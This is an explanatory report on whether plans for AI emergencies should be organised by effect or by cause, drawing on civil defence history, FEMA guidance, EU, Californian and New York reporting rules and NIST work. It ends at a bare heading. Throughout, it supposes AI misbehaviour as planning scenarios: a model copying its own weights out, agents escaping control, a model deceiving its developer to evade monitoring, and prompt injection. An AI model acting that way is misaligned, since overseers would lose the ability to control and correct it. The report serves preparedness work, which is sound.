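# Should plans for AI catastrophes be organised by effect or by cause?

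## What does it mean to plan for effects instead of causes?

A response plan sets out who does what, and with what authority, once an emergency has begun or someone suspects it has. Governments keep such plans for floods, epidemics and chemical spills, and emergencies involving advanced artificial intelligence need them too. Planners can organise the chapters by cause, meaning the actor, fault or process that starts the trouble, with one chapter for theft by a foreign state, say, and another for an AI model that pursues an aim of its own. Or they can organise them by effect, meaning the situation that responders face, whatever produced it.

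Suppose a security researcher looks through an unknown server and finds the weights of a leading company's newest model. Weights are the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who holds a full copy and has enough computing power can run the model without the owner's safeguards. At least four stories could explain the find:

- A foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network and took the file.
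- An employee copied it out, for money or from conviction.
- An engineer left a storage system open by mistake, and a stranger downloaded the contents.
- The model itself, while working on the company's machines, copied its own weights to a place where it could go on running.

On the first morning, nobody knows how the weights leaked, and attribution (finding the cause) may take weeks. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether to ask the hosting firm to cut off the server, which systems to freeze and whom to warn. If the plan has a chapter for each cause, the people on duty must guess the cause before they know which chapter to follow. If it has a single chapter for leaked weights, they can start at once. They will still need to know fairly soon whether the weights were taken by an insider or by the model itself, because they are using that model to help read the logs.

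### The chain and the bow-tie

An emergency of this kind has four parts. The cause is whoever or whatever starts it, such as the disloyal employee. The event is the loss of control, which happens here when the file leaves the company's network. The effect is the resulting situation, in this case a working copy on somebody else's hardware. The harm is what people then suffer, for instance if a criminal gang uses the copy to break into a hospital's computers. Responders may discover these parts in a different order. In the case above, they discover the effect first, so investigators have to trace the cause while others try to prevent the harm.

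Safety engineers draw much the same chain as a "bow-tie". The unwanted event is the knot in the middle. Lines run into it on the left from every mechanism that could cause it, and out of it on the right to the possible outcomes and the damage they do. The engineer then marks barriers on each line, to prevent the event on the left and limit its consequences on the right. For leaked weights, the left side would include staff vetting, caps on how much data can leave a data centre, and restrictions on what a model can reach when it works unsupervised. The right side would include taking the server offline, cancelling any passwords that leaked with the weights, and warning likely targets.

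Prevention has to be planned by cause, since vetting employees does nothing about a storage system that somebody left open by accident. The disagreement is over whether to organise the response to an incident by cause or by effect.

There is an assumption in the shape of the diagram that is easy to miss. Every line passes through one knot, and nothing on the right records which line came in from the left. That omission is harmless only if the cause stops mattering once the event has happened. In the notation of probability:

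P(outcome | event, response, cause) = P(outcome | event, response)

The equation means that once responders know the event has happened and have chosen what to do, learning the cause would not change the odds of any outcome. Where this holds, the best response does not depend on the cause, so a plan loses nothing by ignoring causes. It holds fairly well for a flooded cellar, where the pump works the same whether frost or rust burst the pipe. It is much less obvious for a theft, because the thief may still be inside the network, and what happens to the copy next depends on the thief's aims. Even where the equation fails, the plan may still work nearly as well, because two causes can lead to different odds and still call for the same first steps. Planners call such steps no-regret actions because they are worth taking whatever the cause.

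### Three effects that run into one another

Three effects matter most in what follows.

Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights to a place its owner does not control. The term refers to the event, but responders have to deal with the resulting copy. Deleting that copy would not resolve the problem, because nobody can easily show that there are no others.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible. The systems discussed here are deployed agents, meaning models in use that can run code, send messages or spend money. Writers use different thresholds for what counts as loss of control.

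Disruption of critical infrastructure is the failure of systems whose breakdown endangers a society, such as power, water, communications, finance and health care.

Exfiltration, loss of control and a power grid failure are different kinds of event, but one can lead to another. Exfiltration by itself hurts nobody, though it puts a dangerous model in unknown hands. Loss of control is a process that is still running, while a grid failure is already doing harm. Whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safeguards and run the model, which may lead to agents that nobody controls, and either the thief or the agents could attack a power company. Conversely, an agent that is already out of control may copy its own weights out, and a communications blackout may cut off the operators responsible for shutting an agent down. Whether exfiltration counts as an effect or a cause therefore depends on which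 event the plan is built around.

Planners for ordinary disasters have long known that lists of hazards can mislead. The *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gave state and local officials a sample list and warned them about its limits. A list can make hazards look independent, though an earthquake may break a dam. One heading may cover several causes that need different responses, as "flood" covers both dam failure and heavy rain upstream. It may also cover events with very different consequences, as "terrorism" includes both a conventional bomb and a nuclear detonation. Any list will also omit hazards that nobody expected, which was part of FEMA's reason for wanting a capability that could be used for all hazards. The sample list itself mixes causes with effects, since it includes "power failure (sustained)"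 alongside earthquake and terrorism, either of which could cause one.

### From nuclear war to all hazards

All-hazards planning means preparing common functions for every kind of disaster and adding special instructions only where a hazard needs them. In the United States it grew out of planning for a single cause, nuclear attack. *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1986) traces this history from December 1950, when President Truman created a Federal Civil Defense Administration, the year after the first Soviet atomic test and just after China entered the Korean War. For the next two decades the agency and its successors argued largely about whether to shelter people from an attack or move them out of the cities.

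They seldom had the money for either. Congress granted $31.75 million of the $403 million in the first request. In 1970 the head of civil defence, John Davis, asked for $73.8 million, the lowest civil defence request Congress had ever received, and began to look for a larger role in peacetime disasters, mostly natural ones. The Nixon administration made this official under the name "dual use", which meant that the same local plans and preparations were to serve for attack and for natural disaster. On 5 May 1972 it replaced the Office of Civil Defense with a Defense Civil Preparedness Agency to do both jobs.

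So budgets and politics were a large part of the reason for the change. Blanchard, a FEMA planning specialist, thought the deciding factor was probably the SALT I arms treaty, which Nixon signed three weeks after the reorganisation. The treaty limited missile defences on the theory that each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable, and serious protection against attack fitted badly with that theory. He also wrote that the change led many local directors to lose interest in anything but peacetime disasters, and federal officials to become lax about checking that their money paid for things that would be useful in a nuclear war.

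Under President Carter the agency became part of the new FEMA, and under President Reagan FEMA adopted a multi-hazard system of emergency management. Congress later removed the special emphasis on nuclear attack from the law. James Lee Witt, FEMA's director from 1993, then absorbed what remained of civil defence into an all-hazards mission. According to *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, a critical account of the agency, "all hazards" had come to mean natural disasters. A plan meant to cover every cause can shrink in practice to the most frequent ones, which would not include an AI catastrophe.

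### What the hazard demands and what the response demands

Sociologists made the stronger intellectual case. In *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, written for the month-old Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) drew on seven years of field studies of more than 100 community disasters. They found that many of the problems in those disasters came from the community's own effort to respond rather than from the flood or tornado.

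They therefore separated two sets of demands. "Agent-generated" demands come from the hazard, which disaster researchers call the agent (nothing to do with AI agents). Their list runs to eight:

- warning
- preparations before impact
- search and rescue
- care of the injured and the dead
- welfare of survivors
- restoring essential services
- protection against continuing threats
- keeping order

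How heavy each of these is depends on the hazard. A hurricane leaves time for warning and most explosions do not.

"Response-generated" demands arise because many people and organisations are trying to act at once. Dynes and colleagues listed five of these demands with natural disasters in mind, so the right-hand column below is an analogy.

| Demand | In a natural disaster | With leaked weights |
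| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | Organisations that have never dealt with one another must exchange information | The AI company, the hosting firm and the government need a working channel |
| Continuing assessment | Needs change from minute to minute, and someone must keep track | Someone keeps count of the known copies and who is running them |
| Mobilising people and material | Skilled staff and equipment are often in the wrong place | The few people who understand the model are busy with everything else |
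| Coordination | Groups that normally work apart must share out tasks | Police, companies and regulators agree who approaches whom |
| Control and authority | Someone must be in charge, and others must accept it | Someone needs the legal power to order a server cut off, perhaps in another country |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires knowing who took the weights. This supports common planning better than any claim about similarity would, because disasters are not all alike. Dynes and colleagues counted eight dimensions along which hazards differ, including speed of onset, length of forewarning and how far people can control them, and thought a simple but meaningful typology of hazards was almost impossible. But even if every hazard were unique, an organisation would need working telephones and someone in charge to respond to any of them.

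It is uncertain how far the argument applies to AI. The three sociologists considered only events that do not result from deliberate acts, and expected their findings to apply to other emergencies only to the extent that they share common elements. Unlike a hurricane, an intruder or a model with access to the company's systems might read the responders' email, so even the choice of communication channel can depend on the cause. The sociologists also advised planners to prepare for what was likely and not to let horrendous scenarios paralyse them. Their example of a scenario too large to be useful was a community with 10,000 casualties. Some AI emergencies would be both deliberate and on that scale.

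### Base plan, functional annexes, hazard annexes

By 1996 the idea had become standard advice. FEMA told state and local officials that causes vary greatly, but "the potential effects of emergencies do not". Earthquakes, floods and hurricanes all force people from their homes, so a town can build one organisation for finding them food and shelter, and adjust it a little for how fast each hazard arrives and how long it lasts. FEMA advised against writing a separate plan for every hazard. Separate plans repeat the same work, and none of them fits an emergency that nobody foresaw.

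The layout that follows from this advice has three layers, which FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) describes as follows:

- A base plan gives an overview of the emergency organisation and its strategy.
- Functional annexes each cover one job, such as communications, damage assessment or mass care, and name who does it and with what resources.
- Hazard-specific annexes hold only what is peculiar to one hazard.

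In one of FEMA's examples, the functional annex on mutual aid explains how to borrow staff and equipment from neighbouring towns. The pandemic annex adds that the neighbours may have nothing to lend, because they are in the same trouble. Whatever the two situations share stays in the functional annex, so the planner does not write it out again. American local governments still use this model. ICMA (2026), the association of city and county managers, bases its preparedness advice on FEMA's guide.

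But the layout already mixes sorting by effect with sorting by cause. Functional annexes are organised by task, and the tasks respond to effects. Most of the hazard annexes are organised by cause, such as earthquake, tornado or terrorism, but FEMA's suggested list also includes one for a long power outage, which is an effect. That annex covers how a community copes without electricity for days or weeks, not how to restore it. If a cyberattack blacked out a city, its officials would use both the cyber annex and the outage annex. FEMA's *Structuring the Plan*, a page from a training course, also allows planners to put hazard material inside the functional annexes instead of in separate ones.

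Planners can also handle finer differences with branches, which are options written into a plan in advance. FEMA gives the example of a hurricane that might move up a state's coast, turn inland along a bay, or take a track between the two. Most of the plan is the same for all three tracks, and the branches cover the differences. Planners should write branches only for the important options, not for every variation.

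An AI plan organised by effect could have a common chapter on leaked weights, with one branch for a leak by an insider and another for a model that copied itself. A plan organised by cause could have common annexes that every chapter refers to. Both plans would contain some of each approach, so planners rarely have to choose one outright. They still have to decide whether the people on duty see effects or causes first, and how much of the plan to leave to the branches. A cause-specific branch is worth writing if knowing the cause would change what somebody does, and if they are likely to know it in time.

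## How do laws, companies and governments sort AI emergencies today?

Few of the rules in force today describe how to respond to an AI emergency. They mostly require companies to take precautions against some dangers and to report some incidents to the authorities. The rules tend to sort the dangers by cause, probably because a company has to block a particular path to harm, and the incidents by effect, probably because people notice effects first. This pattern has some informative exceptions.

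### The EU's two lists

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains both lists. It applies to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a company that declines to follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

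The first list contains four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

These are mostly threat models, which are detailed accounts of how a particular cause leads to harm. The entry on cyber offence, for instance, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which specifies both who does the damage and how the model helps them. Loss of control is harder to classify. The Code defines it as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is an effect. But the definition then lists possible origins, such as misalignment, deception and self-replication, and these all lie in the model. If a human saboteur deliberately freed an agent from human control, the case would fit the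 first half of the definition but none of the examples in the second.

The second list sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights"
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights

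Everything here is an effect. The brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" matter because the glossary covers removal of the weights "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The same five-day deadline would apply whether the weights were taken by a foreign intelligence service, a disloyal employee or the model itself. It would presumably also apply if a stranger downloaded them from a file that an engineer had left exposed.

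A company has twice as long to report a death as a leaked file, so the deadlines are not ordered by severity. The most likely reason is that the authorities can still do something about a copied model or a spreading blackout.

The reporting rules do depend on cause at two points. A company has to report an incident only if its model's involvement led to the incident, or if it suspects so "with reasonable likelihood", and the deadline runs from when it learns of that involvement. So the company must first decide whether its own AI was involved, but other questions about cause can wait. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow in later reports, the last of which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

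The Code's precautions distinguish between causes that its reporting rules group together. Companies must run background checks to guard against untrustworthy staff, put models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for sabotage. The Code describes outside attackers who are not states as roughly ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and no prior access. That description is sensible for designing security but would be useless as a trigger for a report, because a company that has just discovered that its model weights were stolen does not know the thief's budget.

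The AI Act's own reporting rule is narrower. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on where a system is used, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these by harm to life or health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment, and does not include leaked weights. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict, so a company whose model had leaked without yet hurting anyone could try to argue that the five-day deadline did not bind it.

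*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act because, apart from some breaches of fundamental rights, an incident must be reported only once harm has occurred. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early as the first aim, but reports made after harm has occurred can give early warning only of later incidents.

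### California and New York wait until somebody is hurt

American state law goes further in the same direction. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four things:

- access to, or modification or exfiltration of, model weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
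- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The items on weights and loss of control apply whatever the cause, but only once someone has been killed or physically injured. The item on catastrophic risk uses both effect and cause. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the harm must come about in one of three ways: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful oversight, or a model's evasion of control.

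The item on deception is defined purely by cause, and as Gomez and colleagues point out, it is the only trigger that requires no confirmed harm. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if its model deceives it in a sufficiently alarming way, but if a spy steals the same model's weights, this law doesn't require an incident report until somebody is injured.

An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The report has no field for the cause. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, but this shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition.

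SB 53's rules on precautions are closer to a list of causes. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties" and how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

New York nearly took a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally defined a safety incident to include "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights. That covers all four stories about the file on the unknown server. The bill listed these causes but treated them alike, giving the company 72 hours to report an incident whatever its cause. An incident could count even if nobody had been hurt, provided it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased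 risk of critical harm".

The legislature then replaced this text. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definition almost word for word, including the injury requirement, and keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline. The 72 hours start when a company concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred. Because of the injury requirement, that may be months after model weights are stolen.

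California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York opened its registration portal for developers in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

### Company thresholds and reports before harm

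The leading companies' safety frameworks start much earlier in the causal chain, at what a model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of these frameworks as a set of capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous AI research. OpenAI's cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and promises to share information with the authorities when a model reaches one.

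A threshold of this kind marks the point at which some cause, such as a would-be terrorist, could lead to a catastrophe. It is not itself a cause, since nobody has yet done anything. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4, although no incident had occurred, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Companies can also change these commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company cannot solve a collective problem alone.

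Two proposals try, in opposite ways, to make a reporting duty start as early as a precaution does. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would require each American developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger, built from specific claims, such as that certain kinds of attacker could not use it for certain kinds of cyberattack. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case", and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency would coordinate containment where appropriate, then investigate the cause, and could order every relevant developer to strengthen its defences.

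The proposal departs from the usual pattern because it takes the trigger for reports directly from the threat models. Its main advantage is that near misses count. Ortega modelled it on the incident regimes for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, where people already take near misses seriously. The drawback is that developers only have to report events that weaken a claim they have made. If a developer never thought to rule out some danger, an event that revealed it might not weaken any claim, so the developer might not have to report it.

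Gomez and colleagues stay closer to effects. They propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and three events go straight to the top whether or not anyone has been harmed: assistance with CBRN weapons, exfiltration of weights, and loss of control by the developer. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report even for a single case. They would skip the wait for harm when three conditions hold together:

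- there is little time to intervene
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself

The last condition is the strongest argument against California's wording. The developer sees that the model's weights have left its systems, and a hospital sees the attack, but neither can connect the two events.

Yet their scheme also relies on cause. Its first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor. Another criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, because some harms are missed when incidents are assessed one at a time. In one case, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak. No single image would have crossed the severity threshold, and the framework registered a grave incident only when the images were treated as one cluster. EU rules already require banks to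 add up computer failures in this way. So even a scheme that sorts by effect may need causal information to measure the size of the effect.

Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents on paper. Under the criteria, five incidents needed escalation, two needed an alert and three needed no international response. This exercise can expose faults in the logic, but it is weak evidence of how officials would use the criteria during a crisis. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents where AI's role was easy to identify, which are the easiest cases for any scheme.

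### National plans

Britain's National Risk Register sorts risks by how they unfold over time instead. It treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure, and reserves its acute category for events with a definite onset. The chronic category fits what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", such as psychological harm to chatbot users, which have no beginning and no single incident to report. It fits stolen weights or a runaway agent badly, because those emergencies begin on a particular day. Planners can still prepare for them, but a response plan needs an event to activate it, and a chronic risk has no such event.

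China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with acute emergencies such as earthquakes and infectious diseases, Zhang and colleagues report. The country's emergency law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. A national standards committee has since written guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

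Zhang and colleagues propose adding Western-style capability thresholds to the first two phases. They focus mainly on prevention, writing that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest measures that would suit many causes, such as restricting access to the dangerous model, fixing the fault and telling the authorities. The proposal therefore switches from threat models before the emergency to common actions once it has started.

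The response to a smaller episode in China followed the same order. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A government vulnerability database warned that misleading instructions, configuration defects or a malicious takeover might cause it to carry out unauthorised operations. These causes are quite different, but a state-backed industry alliance gave one instruction for abnormal behaviour of any kind, "shut down, handle, trace, and rectify", which puts tracing the cause after the shutdown.

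Early American work on AI emergencies started from causes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after speeding up its own development, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get past a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. For each, it considers how the federal government would detect and respond to the threat.

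They recommended formal plans for specific scenarios, but eight of their ten recommendations would help in all three, including a staffed hotline, resident inspectors inside AI companies, regular drills and clear responsibilities for each agency. Although they started from separate causes, the result is close to FEMA's functional annexes.

### The American response guidance splits by cause

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidance many security teams follow, is doing the work that bears most directly on response. The federal AI Action Plan tasked NIST with bringing AI into existing incident response practice. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) presented a plan with two workstreams.

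One workstream covers attacks on AI, in which the AI is "the object". Examples include theft of a model, poisoned training data, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. NIST would update its cybersecurity guidance to cover these. The other workstream covers misuse and malfunction, in which the AI is "the subject" and causes harm. Examples include a criminal using a model to help create a bioweapon and an operational failure in critical infrastructure. NIST would write new recommendations for these.

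The leaked file is hard to classify. Theft by a foreign service clearly belongs with attacks on AI. If the model copied itself out, the AI was the subject, which suggests malfunction. But the system's confidentiality was also broken, which suggests a cybersecurity incident, and the misuse and malfunction category excludes harm that comes from compromised security. An agent that damages a power station raises a similar problem, because the people on duty would need to know whether the agent had malfunctioned or somebody had hijacked it with a prompt injection. In both cases, responders might have to establish the cause before they knew which guidance to open.

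Raunak and Cihon seem aware of the difficulty. They put two questions beside NIST's standard diagram of the incident response cycle and left both for the workshop to discuss: "Is the existing guidance sufficient?" and "Are the resultant incidents any different?" If the answer to the second is mostly no, much of the two documents could be combined.

### Why the lists differ

| Instrument | Basis for precautions | Basis for reports or response | Status in December 2026 |
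| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly cause | Effect, if the company's model was involved | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Where the system is used | Harm | Part of the Act; draft guidance in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly cause | Harm, plus deception by a model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly cause | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
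| Company frameworks | Threat model | Little detail | Written by companies; California requires them |
| National security cases | Threat model | A weakened safety claim | Proposal |
| International escalation criteria | None | Mostly effect, with cause used for grouping | Proposal |
| NIST workstreams | None | Mostly cause | In preparation |

The guess is largely correct for the rules that legislators and regulators have adopted. One practical reason is that a deadline has to start from something the company can observe. If the law allowed five days for a theft and fifteen for an accident, a company would have to determine the cause before it knew its deadline, and it would have a motive to call the theft an accident. The European Commission also wanted companies to report incidents, and the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance would be harder to believe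 if companies had to establish who was at fault in their first report.

These rules differ most in which effect they count. In the bow-tie diagram, the Code's trigger for leaked weights is at the knot, when the file leaves the company's control. California's is at the far right, when people have already been hurt. Neither requires the company to know the cause, but only the Code's gives the authorities a chance to act before the harm. A government could therefore get earlier warnings without sorting by cause, as New York's first draft would have done.

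NIST's split probably has more to do with who already does the work. Security teams have long had procedures for intruders, so attacks on AI can go into an existing guide, but no established profession deals with a model that misbehaves by itself. The split is a reasonable way to divide the drafting between two groups of experts. How well it suits the instructions for people on duty depends on how much the right response changes with the cause.

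## Does grouping by effect cover more of the events nobody foresaw?

Grouping by effect probably does cover more of these events, though by less than it first appears from the numbers. The case for it rests on three claims: causes are many and hard to predict, they lead to a smaller number of effects, and responders often have to act before anyone knows the cause. If all three are right, a plan organised by effect will partly prepare responders for an emergency that a plan organised by cause leaves out because nobody thought of its cause.

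Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI is unusually hard to forecast. Experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude, new abilities can appear abruptly, and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to unfold as planners described it. They therefore argue against governments preparing narrowly for one scenario. Official lists of risks also leave out much of what is uncertain. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

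The evidence for the second step comes from ordinary disasters. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, published *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve*. The report pairs terrorist attacks with accidents and natural disasters that have similar effects. It pairs arson with other fires, dam sabotage with floods, and biological terrorism with epidemics. One expert told GAO that the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 consisted of five familiar routines, for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Only the crime scene routine depended on the crash being deliberate.

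In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) cites a similar view from Richard Hughes, then chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. Hughes thought economists could anticipate the broad effects of a catastrophe even if they could not predict when it would come.

The third step matters most for AI. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, warns that AI systems are so complicated that it can take weeks to understand why one has failed. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds new technology for US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel recommends that, before deployment, every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" that describes what to do with the system during those weeks. Nobody could organise such a plan mainly by cause, because it covers the period when the cause is unknown.

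Even so, the cause may affect what the plan should contain. In-Q-Tel's list of topics for an incident policy includes "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching a system and stopping it. If an intruder is steering the system, watching may reveal who they are and what else they have reached, but if the system has simply broken, watching mostly gives it time to do more damage. A containment plan can set a default, but any default will suit some causes better than others.

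### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much work a shared plan could save. Suppose planners can think of 12 causes, four for each of 3 effects. Responding to any one cause takes 40 tasks. Causes of the same effect share 28 of those tasks (70%), which leaves 12 specific to each cause.

If planners write a separate 40-task plan for each of the 12 causes, they have to prepare 12 × 40 = 480 tasks. If they write a shared core of 28 tasks for each of the three effects and add a branch of 12 tasks for each cause, they have to prepare 3 × 28 + 12 × 12 = 228. If a thirteenth cause that nobody foresaw then leads to one of the three effects, responders will have 28 of their 40 tasks ready. If the planners think of that cause in time, they can add it by preparing 12 new tasks instead of 40.

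In general, with n causes, m effects, T tasks per response and a shared fraction s:

tasks saved = (n − m) × s × T

The saving is proportional to the shared fraction, and so is the number of tasks ready for an unforeseen cause:

| Shared fraction | Tasks to prepare (480 if separate) | Tasks ready for an unforeseen cause (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 156 | 36 |
| 70% | 228 | 28 |
| 50% | 300 | 20 |
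| 30% | 372 | 12 |
| 10% | 444 | 4 |

At 10%, the planners have gone to the trouble of designing a common structure and have almost nothing to put in it.

The example favours planning by effect in several ways. It takes the fraction of the response shared among causes that planners had foreseen and applies it to one they had not. But people tend to overlook a cause because it is unusual, so the response to it may well have less in common with the responses to the others.

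The example also treats every task as equally important. If one of the 12 missing tasks is the one that stops the emergency, having the other 28 ready may not help much. This is a concern for AI because, in a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of them.

Finally, the example assumes that the cause is unforeseen but the kind of effect is not. If an emergency had a new kind of effect, none of the three cores would cover it, and responders could rely only on the most general preparations, such as a working chain of command.

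### Borrowing from the nearest plan

A defender of separate plans can fairly reply that if the thirteenth cause needs the same 28 tasks as other causes of the same effect, responders can find all 28 in any of the four existing plans for that effect. So comparing 28 tasks under the shared core with none under separate plans overstates the shared core's advantage.

With the core, responders know which 28 tasks to trust. If they borrow a plan for theft by a foreign state instead, they get 40 tasks, of which 12 may be useless or harmful in the new situation, and they have to work out which tasks to trust during the emergency.

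How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong task does. Suppose the true cause is one of the four that planners foresaw, but nobody knows which. If all four are equally likely and the people on duty pick a plan at random, they have a one-in-four chance of picking the right plan, with all 40 tasks correct. Otherwise they will have 28 correct tasks and 12 wrong ones. On average, guessing gives them 31 correct tasks and 9 wrong ones, while keeping to the shared core gives them 28 correct and none wrong. Guessing therefore adds three correct tasks and nine wrong ones, so it is worse only if a wrong task does more than a third as much harm as a correct task does good.

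Some wrong steps do little harm, such as calling an agency that turns out not to be needed, but others do more. If a company shuts down a system to stop a malfunction when the real problem is an intruder, the shutdown may alert the intruder, who can then hide.

A team with a shared core can still finish the 28 common tasks and then guess which branch to follow, if waiting looks more dangerous than being wrong. A team with four separate plans could do the same if somebody had marked the common tasks in advance, but marking them is most of the work of writing a shared core.

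Borrowing also assumes that the nearest plan exists and that responders can recognise it. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, a severe disease caused by a coronavirus, that would be the basis for handling any future outbreak. When Hallett asked for the plan, the government gave her no UK-wide plan for SARS or any similar disease, and she was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

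### How much do responses to different disasters have in common?

The most detailed figures come from the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, federal officials wrote 15 *National Planning Scenarios*, intended as the minimum needed to establish the range of tasks responders might face. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

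The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the tasks for each scenario and merged the lists into one of about 1,600 tasks. It chose about 300 of these as critical, then identified 36 capabilities that would cover them. DHS officials told GAO that responders would need about 80% of the tasks whichever scenario occurred. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorism, including all 21 for response and all three for recovery. The five for prevention applied only to terrorism, as we would expect from the bow-tie.

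If AI emergencies were like this, the 70% in the worked example would be too low. But these percentages depend heavily on how finely the work is divided. DHS defined its capabilities in general terms and put the response to weapons of mass destruction under the same heading as ordinary chemical spills, so GAO counted it as common to all hazards. Using two headings would have lowered the shared fraction without changing the work.

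Responders were more divided than the count of capabilities suggests. Of the 54 police, fire, medical and other departments that answered GAO's question, 37 (just over two-thirds) said that responding to terrorism was more similar than different, or very similar, to responding to other disasters. Twelve departments named radiological and biological attacks among the emergencies they were least prepared for. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the proportions can't be generalised.

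The scenarios also show how a list of causes can reflect recent fears. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the list of capabilities was skewed because 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism. If 30 of the 36 capabilities were still useful for every kind of disaster, the skew may have harmed the list less than they suggest.

In 2005 almost three-quarters of the US Department of Homeland Security's grant money for first responders went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. State officials and local responders told the Government Accountability Office that this was too much, and that they would rather buy equipment they could use in any emergency.

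An AI planner who relied on past incidents could make the opposite mistake. Brennen reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents that appeared in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. A plan based on those figures would have covered accidents in detail and included very little about theft. Grouping by effect gives some protection against both errors, because a chapter on leaked weights is useful whether planners have worried too much or too little about spies.

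### Hurricane Katrina

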